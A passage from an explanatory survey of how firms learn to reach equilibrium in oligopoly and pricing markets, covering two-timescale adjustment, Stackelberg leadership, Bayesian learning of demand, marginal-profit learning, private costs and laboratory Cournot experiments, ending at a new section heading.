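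*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier example, in which competing firms move towards their best responses while a planner slowly adjusts a tax on each unit. The planner wants to maximize total profit minus the cost of pollution, which is λ times the sum of the firms' squared outputs. With two firms, no production costs and λ = 2, the tax rises to 0.625 per unit and each firm's output falls from 1/3 to 1/8. The result also holds for four or more firms, because each moves a shrinking fraction of the way to its best response.

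Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence when λ is greater than δ, the amount by which an extra unit of output lowers the market price. This condition is stricter than necessary. Substituting the firms' equilibrium outputs into the tax rule shows that the tax converges for any positive λ, provided every firm keeps producing.

These theorems apply to a slow side that keeps getting slower relative to the fast side. But an operator that revises its price once a year is as slow relative to its users in the tenth year as in the first.

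### A ratio that stays fixed

*Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) keeps both adjustment speeds constant. Drivers arrive at random and choose between parallel roads, mostly favouring those with a lower combined delay and toll. In each period, on average a fraction *μ* of the cars on each road leave, and the authority moves each toll a fraction *a* of the way to the delay that an extra car would impose on the others.

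Because cars keep arriving at random, traffic and tolls never settle completely. In the long run, their mean squared distance from the optimum is at most of order μ + a/μ. Changing tolls more slowly reduces a/μ. Slower turnover of cars reduces μ, because random arrivals matter less, but raises a/μ, because tolls then change faster relative to traffic. In simulations with six roads, μ is 0.05 and a is 0.0015, giving a speed ratio a/μ of 0.03, and both traffic and tolls end up near the optimum. The bound leaves out constants, so it can't be used to find the ratio needed for a given accuracy.

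*The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (2026) gives a tighter bound for processes in which both variables are pulled steadily towards equilibrium. The bound is of order α + β²/α², where α is the fast step and β is the slow one. With the speeds from the toll simulation, the two terms would be 0.05 and 0.0009, although unknown constants multiply both. Once the second term is this small, slowing the price further barely lowers the bound, because most of it comes from the size of the fast steps.

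For linear processes, *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) shows that the variables settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation. If random errors are correlated across periods, the variables' averages differ slightly from equilibrium, by an amount proportional to the two step sizes. The variance of each variable depends only on its own step size, so a price that moves in small steps fluctuates little.

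A fixed ratio can still be too large for the process to converge. *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) contains a linear example that diverges when the two speeds are too close, as the contrived price rule does when r is above 1, and converges when they are far enough apart. A ratio that tends to zero is appealing largely because it must eventually pass the threshold for convergence, so the process converges whatever constants it starts with, even if nobody knows the threshold.

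Some results quantify the ratio. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) gives an explicit upper limit for its initial value, but the other conditions still require the ratio to get arbitrarily close to zero. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows how to calculate a finite threshold for two players with exactly opposed interests. The threshold guarantees stability only near an equilibrium, and it doesn't carry over directly to firms and users because both can gain from a sale.

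Separate timescales are not always necessary, either. Maheshwari and colleagues cite several studies in which an operator steers players to a desired equilibrium by changing incentives as fast as the players adapt. One of these operators has to solve an optimization problem in every period, and another has to know how the players update their strategies.

### Why the slower side leads

A firm that seldom changes its price earns most of its revenue after users have reacted, so it should judge each price by the market share that price will eventually produce. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader makes a choice and a follower responds to it. Users are the followers because the firm's price will still be in place after they respond.

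The monopolist's share x settles at 1 − p, so each increase in its price p eventually lowers the share by the same amount. Revenue therefore changes with price at a rate of x − p, which is zero at a price of 0.5. If the share never changed, the rate would be x, and a slightly higher price would always bring in more revenue. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) includes the follower's reaction in a learning rule, where the leader adds the direct effect of its choice to the indirect effect through that reaction. The leader has to learn more slowly than the follower because the calculation assumes that the follower has already settled.

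A slow firm becomes a leader only if it takes its faster rival's reaction into account. In the linear two-firm market, suppose firm 2 responds instantly and firm 1 slowly. If firm 1 keeps moving towards its best response to firm 2's current output, both still end up producing 1/3. If firm 1 allows for firm 2's reaction, it produces 1/2, firm 2 produces 1/4, and firm 1 earns 0.125 instead of 0.111.

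The roles of leader and follower can also be reversed. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails that get past the current filter. If the filter is retrained every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, each batch mostly faces a filter that has already adapted to it, so spammers do best by anticipating how the filter will change. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies organizations that use predictive models and people who adapt to them, and proves that learning leads to the outcome in which the slower side is the leader, provided the faster side makes enough updates between the slower side's moves.

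In one pricing example, ride-hailing drivers log off together, wait for the platform's algorithm to raise fares, and then return. The algorithm reacts so quickly that the drivers can move first and count on its response. Mobile subscribers could use the same tactic on an operator that repriced every hour, but only if they acted together, since one subscriber is too small to affect the price.

An organization can do better by following than by leading. Zrnic and colleagues find that when the organization uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and people want the highest possible score, both sides prefer the outcome in which the people lead.

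### Measuring demand too early

A firm must know how large users' reaction will be to account for it. Alpcan and colleagues assume that the designer knows the size of the reaction accurately, and point out that slow price changes make it easier to estimate. If a firm measures the reaction too early, its price may still converge, but to the wrong value.

In an invented example, a monopolist's share of users eventually settles at 1 − p when its price is p, and a random tenth of users reconsider in each period. Starting from a settled share, the firm raises its price by 0.05 and measures its share six periods later. By then, 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of users have reconsidered at least once, so the share has fallen by 0.023, although it will eventually fall by 0.05. The firm concludes that demand is less than half as sensitive to price as it really is.

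If the firm keeps using this estimate, it stops changing its price when x = 0.47p, because it then believes a small price change would leave revenue the same. Users stop moving when x = 1 − p. Both conditions hold at a price of about 0.68, where the firm earns 0.217 per period instead of the 0.25 it would earn at 0.5.

The table shows how it gets there if it begins at the best price, 0.5, and chooses a new price every six periods.

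| Periods since start | Price until now | Share | Revenue | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.784 |
| 6 | 0.784 | 0.367 | 0.288 | 0.784 |
| 12 | 0.784 | 0.297 | 0.232 | 0.708 |
| 18 | 0.708 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.668 |
| 24 | 0.668 | 0.312 | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Limit | 0.681 | 0.319 | 0.217 | 0.681 |

After six periods, the firm's share and revenue are exactly what it predicted, and revenue is 15% higher than before. But many users have yet to reconsider, and by the next review revenue has fallen below its original level.

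The firm is partly a leader here because it sees some of users' reaction to its price. If it ignored the reaction, it would keep raising its price, and if it saw the whole reaction, it would charge 0.5. A firm that sees a fraction s of the reaction settles at a price of 1/(1 + s). If the firm measured the reaction after one period, it would settle at a price of 0.91 and earn revenue of 0.083, compared with 0.58 and 0.243 if it measured after 12 periods.

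How long the firm should wait depends on how much revenue it loses by setting the wrong price. Revenue changes little near the best price, so a firm that waits 17 periods, long enough to see 83% of users' reaction, loses less than 1% of the maximum revenue. A firm that reviews its price every 20 periods could therefore do well even if users have not fully settled.

Early measurements can also overstate users' reaction to a price change. In the mobile market, where users overshoot, an entrant that slightly changed its price from equilibrium would see 172% of the eventual effect after one period and 48% after two. If demand settles at 1 − p, a firm that relied on the one-period figure would charge too little, about 0.37.

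The firm in the table has one chance to notice its mistake. Between periods 6 and 12 its price doesn't change, yet its share falls from 0.367 to 0.297. A firm that believed users had settled would attribute the fall to weaker demand and cut its price. It could instead hold its price and see whether users kept leaving.

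## What if a firm does not know the demand curve or its rivals' costs?

A firm needs at least an estimate of demand to calculate its best response. If it learns about demand from its own sales, its estimate affects how much it produces, and its output determines which part of the demand curve it observes. The firm can therefore stop learning while its estimate is still wrong. Not knowing rivals' costs is often less of a problem, because a firm can respond to its rivals' actions without knowing the reasons for them.

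### Responding to a belief about demand

In their 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues combine best responses with learning. Firms know that the demand curve is one of a finite list, but not which one. A public platform, such as an online marketplace, publishes a belief, which gives each curve a probability. In each period the firms choose their outputs, the market produces a price that includes random noise, and the platform updates the belief by Bayes's rule. It multiplies each curve's probability by how likely the observed price would be under that curve, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Each firm responds to its rivals' latest outputs as if demand were the average of the curves, weighted by the belief.

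Wu and colleagues prove that the belief about the demand curve and the firms' outputs both converge with probability 1. The limiting outputs are an equilibrium for firms that hold the limiting belief. Every demand curve that still has positive probability gives the same distribution of prices at those outputs as the true curve, but these curves may differ at other outputs.

The theorem assumes that the true curve is on the list and starts with a positive probability. It also assumes that best responses reach an equilibrium under any fixed belief. If the curves on the list are linear, their average is linear too, so two firms that respond simultaneously meet this condition, but four don't.

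The proof first shows that the belief settles. Suppose the true curve makes a high price 60% likely and a false curve makes it 40% likely. A high price multiplies the odds of the false curve against the true one by 2/3, and a low price multiplies them by 3/2. The odds stay the same on average, since 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. This makes them a martingale, and a martingale that can't fall below zero must settle with probability 1.

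To show that the firms' outputs converge, Wu and colleagues compare them with the outputs the firms would choose if the belief stayed at its final value from some period on. They assume that these hypothetical outputs converge. Similar beliefs lead to similar best responses, so the later the belief is fixed, the closer the actual outputs stay to the hypothetical ones, and the actual outputs converge as well.

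Once outputs have almost stopped changing, each new price is nearly an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The probability a firm assigns to any demand curve that predicts a different distribution then falls exponentially fast. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and a false curve's predicted price is wrong by d, the log of that curve's odds against the true curve falls by d²/(2σ²) per period on average.

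The same result holds if the platform updates the belief less and less often. Firms then have time to reach the equilibrium for each belief before the next update, so this is timescale separation with the belief as the slow variable.

Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022) give a more general account in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025. They allow any adjustment rule that converges under a fixed belief, including small steps toward higher profit. They add the condition that each belief has either a single equilibrium or several that are clearly separate, because outputs could otherwise keep drifting among neighbouring equilibria after the belief had settled. The later version lists simultaneous best responses as a convergent rule for quantity competition only when there are two firms.

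### Two curves that cross

In Wu and colleagues' example, two firms with no production costs consider two demand curves. The true price is 2 − Q, where Q is total output, but the firms think it could also be 4 − 3Q. If they give the true curve a probability of θ, the average curve is (4 − 2θ) − (3 − 2θ)Q, and each firm's equilibrium output is (4 − 2θ)/(9 − 6θ). The table shows outcomes at five beliefs, with profits averaged over the noise.

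| Probability of the true curve | Output of each firm | Price on the true curve | Price on the false curve | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 1.111 | 1.333 | 0.494 |
| 0.25 | 0.467 | 1.067 | 1.200 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.556 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |

If the two firms know the true demand curve, they produce 2/3 each. If they think the two possible curves are equally likely, they produce 1/2 each. At that total output of 1, the price is 1 under both curves, so the firms see the price they expected and have no reason to change their belief. Wu and colleagues show that these are the only two resting points of the process.

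They compare the false resting point to a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Here, each firm believes that an extra unit of output lowers the price by 2, but it actually lowers the price by 1. If its rival produces 0.5, a firm's most profitable output is 0.75, which would raise its profit from 0.5 to about 0.56.

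The mistake happens to raise both firms' profits. A monopolist facing the true curve would produce 1, so the misinformed firms share the monopoly profit without any agreement. If they learned the true curve, each would earn 11% less. The gain depends on where these curves happen to cross, and with other curves a false belief could leave both firms worse off.

Players can reach a false resting point even when their responses are not short-sighted. In *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020) also consider players who move towards the equilibrium for their current belief instead of playing a best response. These players can come to rest at the same wrong outputs because they learn from the same prices.

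### How firms get stuck

Wu and colleagues' results don't rule out the firms ending up at the false resting point. The martingale gives the probability of this when prices are so noisy that each one barely changes the belief, and the firms stay at the equilibrium for their current belief. As θ approaches 1/2, total output approaches 1 and the firms learn less and less from prices. The belief can get ever closer to 1/2 but can't cross it.

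If the firms start with θ = 0.4, they therefore always end up at 1/2. If they start with θ = 2/3, the odds of the false curve against the true one are 0.5. These odds must settle at either 0 if the firms learn the truth or 1 if they end up at the false resting point. The average of the odds must stay at 0.5, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

Updating the belief less often can help identify the true demand curve. At θ = 0.4, total output is 0.970, and the two curves' predicted prices differ by 0.061. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single price provides almost no evidence about which curve is right. But the average of 1,000 prices has a standard error of about 0.016, so a platform that waited for all 1,000 before changing the belief would probably identify the true curve. If the platform updated after every price, the firms would move towards the uninformative output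 before it had collected enough evidence.

### Small experiments

A firm can also escape a false belief about demand by experimenting. Suppose one firm raises its output from 0.5 to 0.6 while its rival stays at 0.5. The true curve gives an average price of 0.9, while the false curve predicts 0.7. The firm expects to lose 0.02, but its profit rises by 0.04 on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten such trials would typically move the odds from even to about 150 to 1 in favour of the true curve.

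A trial a tenth as large gives a firm a hundredth as much information, and the expected loss is also a hundredth as large. The firm can therefore gather the same evidence for the same total expected loss by running a hundred times as many trials.

Wu and colleagues show that small experiments are enough for firms to reach the informed equilibrium, without learning the whole demand curve, if each firm's profit is concave in its own output. Profit then has a single peak however many units the others produce. Experiments near a resting point eventually eliminate every demand curve that gives wrong prices there, though the remaining curves may still be wrong about much higher or lower outputs. So each firm's output there actually earns more than nearby outputs, and because profit has a single peak, it also earns more than any other output.

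Profit might peak at two different prices if, for example, a second group of customers would buy only at half the current price. A firm that varied its price by only a few percent would never discover those customers.

The platform shares its belief with everyone, so a firm that experiments also informs its rivals. Wu and colleagues leave open when profit-maximizing players would choose to experiment. In the two-curve example, the experimenting firm gains at first, but both firms earn less once they know which curve is correct.

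Experiments can't lead firms to the true demand curve if it isn't on their list of possible curves. Suppose the firms are certain that an extra unit lowers the price by 3 and are unsure only about the price at zero output. That price is really 2, but they would come to believe it is 3.6 and produce 0.4 each. At a total output of 0.8, this belief gives a price of 3.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is also the true price. Trials at other outputs would contradict the firms' belief, but every curve on their list has the wrong slope.

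Wu and colleagues extend the 2021 results to firms that estimate demand by ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. Output must vary for this to work. If total output is always 1, the firms see only the price at that output and cannot estimate the slope.

### Following marginal profit

A firm can adjust without a list of demand curves if it can tell whether producing a little more would raise its profit. In the earlier linear market, marginal profit equals the price minus the firm's own output. The firm can increase its output a little when marginal profit is positive and reduce it a little when marginal profit is negative, instead of jumping to its best response.

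*Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2019) studies players who take small steps like these using noisy estimates of their marginal payoffs. The errors must average zero and have limited variance. If an equilibrium is "variationally stable", players who start nearby reach it with high probability. If this stability holds over all possible choices, players reach the equilibrium with probability 1 from any starting point.

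Variational stability means that away from equilibrium, the players' marginal payoffs point back towards it on the whole. To check this, multiply each player's distance from its equilibrium choice by its marginal payoff and add up the results. The sum must be negative. In the linear market, if firm i produces eᵢ more than its equilibrium output and E is the sum of these errors, its marginal profit is −eᵢ − E. The sum is therefore

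−(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) − E²,

which is negative unless every firm is at its equilibrium output. This holds for any number of firms, including the four that never settle when they jump to their best responses simultaneously.

### Trial outputs and prices

A firm that doesn't know the slope of demand can estimate its marginal profit by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower output and comparing the profits. A firm that competes on price can do the same with two prices. The comparison is accurate if the rival doesn't change its own output or price between the two trials. At equilibrium, with both firms producing 1/3, outputs of 0.343 and 0.323 earn the same profit, so the firm correctly concludes that it has no reason to change its output.

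If the rival runs its own trials at the same time, the firm may mistake their effect for its own. Suppose the rival raises its output from 0.323 to 0.343 while the firm lowers its own from 0.343 to 0.323. The rival's change reduces the firm's profit by about 0.007, so the firm would estimate its marginal profit at about 1/3 instead of zero. Such errors average out if each firm tosses its own coin to decide whether to try the higher output first.

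The effects of a rival's output changes don't average out if both firms always try higher outputs in the same periods. Each firm then sees the price fall twice as much as it would if only one had expanded. When both produce q, each therefore measures its marginal profit as 1 − 4q instead of 1 − 3q. The firms settle at 1/4 each, which is half the monopoly output, even if neither knows that it has a rival.

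A firm can even learn from a single realised profit per period. It randomly raises or lowers its planned output by a small amount, δ, divides the resulting profit by δ, and reverses the sign if it lowered output. In the linear market, this gives the correct marginal profit on average if the firms randomise independently, but individual estimates are very noisy. At equilibrium, where each firm earns about 0.111, a δ of 0.01 produces estimates of about +11 or −11 when the true value is zero. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos nevertheless proved in 2018 that players who adjust this way reach equilibrium with probability 1 if their adjustment steps and δ shrink at suitable rates and the game satisfies a monotonicity condition, which the linear market does.

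### Learning from prices, demand or a record of payoffs

*Spectrum Trading for Device-to-Device Communication In Cellular Networks* (Karimzadeh Farshbafan, Bahonar and Khajehrayeni, 2021) compares partial adjustment towards a best response with adjustment by estimated marginal profit. Several sellers offer radio spectrum to a pair of nearby devices that want to communicate directly. Everyone submits a straight-line supply or demand curve and sees the market-clearing price, but not the others' curves. In simulations, partial adjustment towards a best response reached equilibrium faster and depended less on the chosen speed of adjustment. The comparison covers only this auction, so it doesn't show that best responses are faster in general.

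In some markets, firms can find equilibrium prices without estimating marginal profit. Gajić, Huang and Rimoldi (2010), in *Competition of Wireless Providers for Atomic Users*, study providers that each have a fixed amount of capacity to sell. Under a condition on users' preferences, the game has a single equilibrium, in which users buy exactly the capacity available. Gajić and colleagues design a process that always converges to it if the update rates meet mild conditions. A provider needs to know only how much users demand from it, and users need to know only the prices. The process relies on equilibrium prices clearing the market, so it wouldn't suit a firm that could earn more by leaving capacity unsold.

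When firms choose from a short list of outputs, they can record the profit each choice has earned. With five firms and three possible outputs, a firm using ordinary fictitious play would have to learn its average profit for each of 243 combinations of outputs. If its profit depends only on how many rivals choose each output, and not on which rivals do, the number falls to 45.

*Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (Kara and Başar, 2025) presents a way to speed up learning. Players observe each other's choices and their own payoffs, which may be random, and update their payoff estimates faster than their beliefs about rivals. Kara and Başar prove that players get close to an equilibrium wherever ordinary fictitious play would converge, provided payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions. Quantity competition with linear demand has this form,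 because each rival's output lowers a firm's profit by a separate amount.

### Private costs that change every period

Now suppose firms know demand but not each other's costs. Two firms face a price of 1 − Q, and each privately draws a new unit cost every period, independently of the other and of earlier periods, with an average of 0.2. A strategy is now a rule that gives an output for each possible cost. If firm 1 expects its rival to produce m on average, its best rule is to produce (1 − c − m)/2, where c is its own cost.

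Averaged over its possible costs, a firm's expected output is (0.8 − m)/2, where m is its rival's expected output. If both firms start at zero and repeatedly respond to each other's expected output, their expected outputs move to 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, and converge to about 0.267. In equilibrium, a firm with cost c produces 0.367 − c/2. For example, if costs are 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, a low-cost firm produces 0.367 and a high-cost firm produces 0.167.

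To respond, a firm needs to know its rival's average output, but not the rival's possible costs, their probabilities, or the rule the rival uses to choose its output. Each extra unit the rival produces lowers the firm's profit by the same amount, so only the rival's average output matters for the firm's expected profit. To calculate the equilibrium in advance, the firm would also need to know the rival's average cost.

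But a firm sees only one output from its rival each period, and that output depends on a cost that the rival is about to redraw. Suppose both firms respond to the last output they saw. If a rival with zero costs has just produced 0.367, a high-cost firm produces 0.117 instead of its equilibrium output of 0.167. In the next period, the rival may have a high cost and produce much less.

These fluctuations never die out. With costs of 0 or 0.4, the variance of each firm's output is a third higher than in equilibrium, and average profit is 0.078 instead of 0.081. In effect, each firm treats random changes in its rival's costs as changes in the rival's rule.

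If each firm instead responds to the average of all its rival's past outputs, as in fictitious play, the random changes gradually cancel out. Both averages approach 0.267, and each firm's output then varies only with its own cost. A firm worried about lasting changes could use a moving average. If the latest output had a weight of one-tenth, the remaining errors would reduce the firm's profit by only about 0.2%.

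### Related costs

Relying on a rival's average output can mislead a firm if their costs are related. Suppose both firms buy the same raw material, so their costs are always equal, at either 0 or 0.4. A low-cost firm should then expect its rival to produce more than average. In equilibrium, both produce 1/3 when the cost is 0 and 1/5 when it is 0.4. But if they respond only to each other's average output, they settle at 0.367 and 0.167, the same outputs as with independent costs. Each firm correctly expects its rival to produce 0.267 on average, but its choices aren't true best responses. When the cost is 0, for example, its rival produces 0.367, and the firm would do better to produce 0.317.

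A firm could correct this mistake by averaging its rival's output separately for periods when its own cost was low. It would then see that the two firms' outputs rise and fall together. As with unknown demand, the outputs the firms settle on depend on which observations they compare with their beliefs.

Some economic models let players disagree permanently about the probabilities of different costs, but assume that they correctly predict each other's strategies, meaning how each player's actions depend on its costs. In *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (2004), Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine argue that learning would justify this combination only under quite restrictive assumptions. Players who observed enough to learn each other's strategies would usually learn the probabilities of the costs too, and would stop disagreeing. Players who observed less might never learn each other's strategies,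 and could instead settle at a self-confirming equilibrium.

Even a firm that doesn't know the probabilities of its rival's possible costs can rule out some outputs. In *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, van Sloun (2025) finds the limits by repeatedly calculating best responses to the most extreme beliefs. In the linear market, suppose both firms know only that costs lie between 0 and 0.4. A firm never produces more than 0.5, so a rival with the highest cost produces at least 0.05. A firm should therefore produce no more than 0.475, which raises the rival's minimum. Repeating these steps leaves a firm with no costs a range of 0.267 to 0.467. If that firm learns that its rival produces 0.267 on average, its best output is 0.367.

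### Price competition with private costs

When the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales, a firm needs to know how likely each price is to undercut its rivals, not just their average price. It can estimate this from past prices. For a price of 0.6, for example, it can count how often every rival charged more.

Suppose two firms sell identical products, demand at price p is 1 − p, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the rival always charges its cost, a price of p undercuts it with probability 1 − p, so a firm with cost c expects a profit of (1 − p)²(p − c). Its best price is (1 + 2c)/3. This is also the equilibrium rule, so if both firms start by charging their costs, they reach equilibrium in one round of best responses. A firm with a cost of 0.4 charges 0.6. If both firms had this cost and knew it, competition would push the price down to 0.4 and leave them no profit.

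Firms may find it harder to reach the equilibrium by gradually changing their pricing rules. *Stability Beyond Minty* (Höhener and Bichler, 2026) studies this game for different numbers of firms, cost distributions and demand curves. It proves that the Minty condition, a standard condition for convergence, fails for some pricing rules arbitrarily close to equilibrium. This condition is closely related to variational stability and requires that marginal profits, taken together, never point away from equilibrium.

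The counterexample lowers prices slightly for a narrow range of low costs, which makes the pricing rule first flatter and then steeper than in equilibrium. Where the rule is flatter, rivals' prices are closer together, so a small price cut wins more sales. This stronger incentive to undercut outweighs the weaker incentive where the rule is steeper, so marginal profits push prices further below equilibrium.

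Learning can still converge when the Minty condition fails, so Höhener and Bichler look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the firms adjust. If one exists, the process converges from every starting point. To make the search manageable, they build pricing rules from two, three or four straight segments. Combining these three options with 27 market settings and three versions of the learning process gives 243 cases. They verify that the Minty condition fails in 111 of them.

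A computer search found a candidate function in all 243 cases. The function had a positive guaranteed rate of decrease in 237 of them, and the rate rounded to zero in the other six. These results are numerical, and Höhener and Bichler accept a candidate as a certificate only after further checks within set tolerances. They prove that, with a valid certificate, the process still converges when estimates of marginal profit remain noisy, as long as the steps shrink quickly enough.

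Höhener and Bichler contrast their results with work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on firms with private costs and differentiated products. Liu and colleagues prove convergence under a stricter condition than Minty's, and their own calculations suggest that this condition can fail in relevant markets.

All firms in Höhener and Bichler's process share one pricing rule and update it together, which makes the process a method for computing an equilibrium. Firms that learned separately could have different rules and make different errors, and a Lyapunov function for a shared rule doesn't guarantee that such firms would converge.

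## What do experiments and real markets show?

In laboratory markets, people who choose quantities or prices often end up near the Nash equilibrium. They usually move only part of the way toward their best responses, and some copy their rivals. Power companies in a new British electricity market also settled near equilibrium after about three and a half years of monthly bidding.

### Four firms that should never settle

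*Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002) tested a four-firm market that never settles if all firms best-respond at once. Subjects played in groups of four, each choosing an output between 0 and 100 in each of 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2. Firms that always best-responded would end up alternating between 0 and 49.5 each.

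Subjects knew demand and costs, and after each period they saw the price and the other three firms' total output. Huck and colleagues added an on-screen calculator that found the best response to any total subjects entered, to give best-response dynamics "the best chance possible". Subjects used it in about two periods out of three.

In six of the groups, everyone could change their output every period. In the other six, each subject had a one-in-three chance of having to repeat their last output, which in theory is enough to make best responses converge.

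| | Everyone can revise | Two-thirds can revise, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for best responses | Never settles | Settles |
| Equilibrium total output | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Average total output, last 20 periods | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Standard deviation of total output, first half | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation of total output, second half | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Both kinds of group produced slightly more than the equilibrium output, and their fluctuations shrank over time. Huck and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of group. Six groups of each kind are too few to detect a small difference, but swings in total output between 0 and 198 would have been obvious.

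### Best response, partial adjustment or imitation?

Only about 5% of choices matched the best response exactly. Where everyone could revise, about half of the choices left output unchanged or moved it less than 80% of the way to the best response, and 22% moved it away. Partial adjustment could explain the choices that fell short but not those that moved away. Fictitious play, in which firms respond to the average of all past outputs, did worse, as nearly half of the choices moved in the opposite direction from its predictions.

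Huck and colleagues got a better fit by combining best responses with imitation. When all subjects could revise their output, they moved it about 43% of the way toward their best response, plus about 32% of the way toward the other firms' average.

This mixture explains why the market settled. If all four firms produce 1 unit too much, each firm's best response is 2.5 units below its current output. Each firm cuts its output by 43% of that gap, or about 1.07 units. Imitation adds nothing, because each firm's output already equals the average of the others. The excess therefore almost disappears in one period. The observed correlation between total output in consecutive periods was also close to zero, at −0.04.

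When all firms make the same error, imitating the average has the same effect as leaving output unchanged, so we can't tell imitation from partial adjustment by looking at total output. We can tell them apart by looking at the differences between firms' outputs, which shrink faster with imitation. If firms moved 43% of the way to their best responses and did nothing else, 79% of any difference would remain after one period. If they also imitated the average, only 37% would remain.

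Subjects may also imitate the most successful firm, which pushes output away from the equilibrium and towards the level at which profit disappears. This happens because the largest producer earns the most as long as the price is above cost. Suppose three of the four firms produce the equilibrium output of 19.8 and the fourth produces 25. The price falls to 15.6, and the fourth firm earns 365 while the others earn 289. The fourth would have earned 392 by staying at 19.8, but it now has the highest profit in the market. If the others copy it, output rises and everyone earns less.

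Whether subjects imitate depends on what they can see. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, varied the information subjects received. Some subjects followed best responses. Others imitated successful firms when they had the information to do so, and this imitation made markets more competitive. *Experiments on Cournot Competition*, in EconPort's online handbook, gives the results by treatment. When subjects knew demand, costs and total output, outputs moved towards the Nash equilibrium. When they also saw each rival's output and profit, outputs rose towards the competitive level. When they saw rivals' outputs and profits but didn't know demand or costs, outputs fluctuated widely.

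*Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (2013) recorded which information subjects chose to look at and what they produced. Adaptive learning explained most of their behaviour, but those who looked at individual rivals' choices tended to imitate the most successful rival. So a firm that can observe its rivals may imitate them, even though it has the information it needs to best-respond.

A market can also fail to reach the Nash equilibrium when sellers don't know demand. EconPort describes an experiment by Holt and Villamil in which four sellers had no information about demand. Prices ended up near the competitive level, far from the Cournot price.

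Ding and colleagues point to long experiments in which subjects changed their rules over time, so 40 periods may be too few to show where a market settles.

### A stable total without stable firms

Average output can be close to equilibrium even if firms never settle on stable outputs. Rassenti and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, studied markets with five sellers who had private information. Averaged over periods and experiments, total output was slightly above equilibrium. But it kept changing from period to period, and the sellers' individual choices differed too much to count as having converged.

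Huck and colleagues suggest that large cost differences between the sellers may explain why individual choices didn't converge. They also point out that the five-seller experiment had no comparison group in which best responses should converge. Without one, it is hard to tell whether unstable best responses or something else kept the sellers from settling.

Even so, it comes closer than the four-firm experiment to the case of incomplete information. A firm can reasonably use a rival's output as a guide to its own when their costs are identical. But if costs differ, a high-cost firm that copies a low-cost rival will produce too much, and copying cannot bring every firm to its own equilibrium output.

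### Instability that partial adjustment can't cure

In *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, Cox and Walker (1998) compared stable and unstable equilibria in two-firm markets, some with constant and some with decreasing marginal costs. They found that stability made a difference.

A market can have both kinds of equilibrium if costs fall quickly enough as output rises. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and a firm's marginal cost is 0.6 − 1.2q, where q is its output. Its best response to a rival's output of r is (0.4 − r)/0.8, or zero if that is negative. In one equilibrium, both firms produce 0.222. But if one firm raises its output by 0.01, the other cuts its own by 0.0125. If the firms take turns responding, these reactions grow until one firm produces 0.5 and the other produces nothing. That is also an equilibrium, called a boundary equilibrium because one firm is at the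 lowest output it can choose.

After a few periods, Cox and Walker's subjects played the equilibrium with both firms producing if it was stable but not if it was unstable, as theory predicted. Contrary to theory, they didn't play the stable boundary equilibria in the unstable case, and their choices away from equilibrium didn't fit the learning models.

These results may differ from those for four firms because the type of instability is different. With four firms and constant costs, partial adjustment is enough to stop best responses from overshooting. In the two-firm example, the firms' outputs move apart. Even if both firms move only halfway to their best responses each period, the difference between their outputs grows by 12.5%.

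Imitation would make the two firms' outputs converge. If the firms combined best responses and imitation with the weights estimated for the four-firm market, the difference between their outputs would roughly halve each period, and both would settle at 0.222. Cox and Walker's subjects didn't settle at the unstable equilibrium, so the four-firm mixture probably doesn't describe how people learn in general.

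Stability also seems to matter when firms choose prices. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, studied a market whose only equilibrium has sellers charging a range of prices. Sellers' prices were distributed much as predicted when the parameters made this equilibrium stable under adaptive adjustment, but tended to be higher than in equilibrium when the parameters made it unstable.

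### Approaching supermodularity step by step

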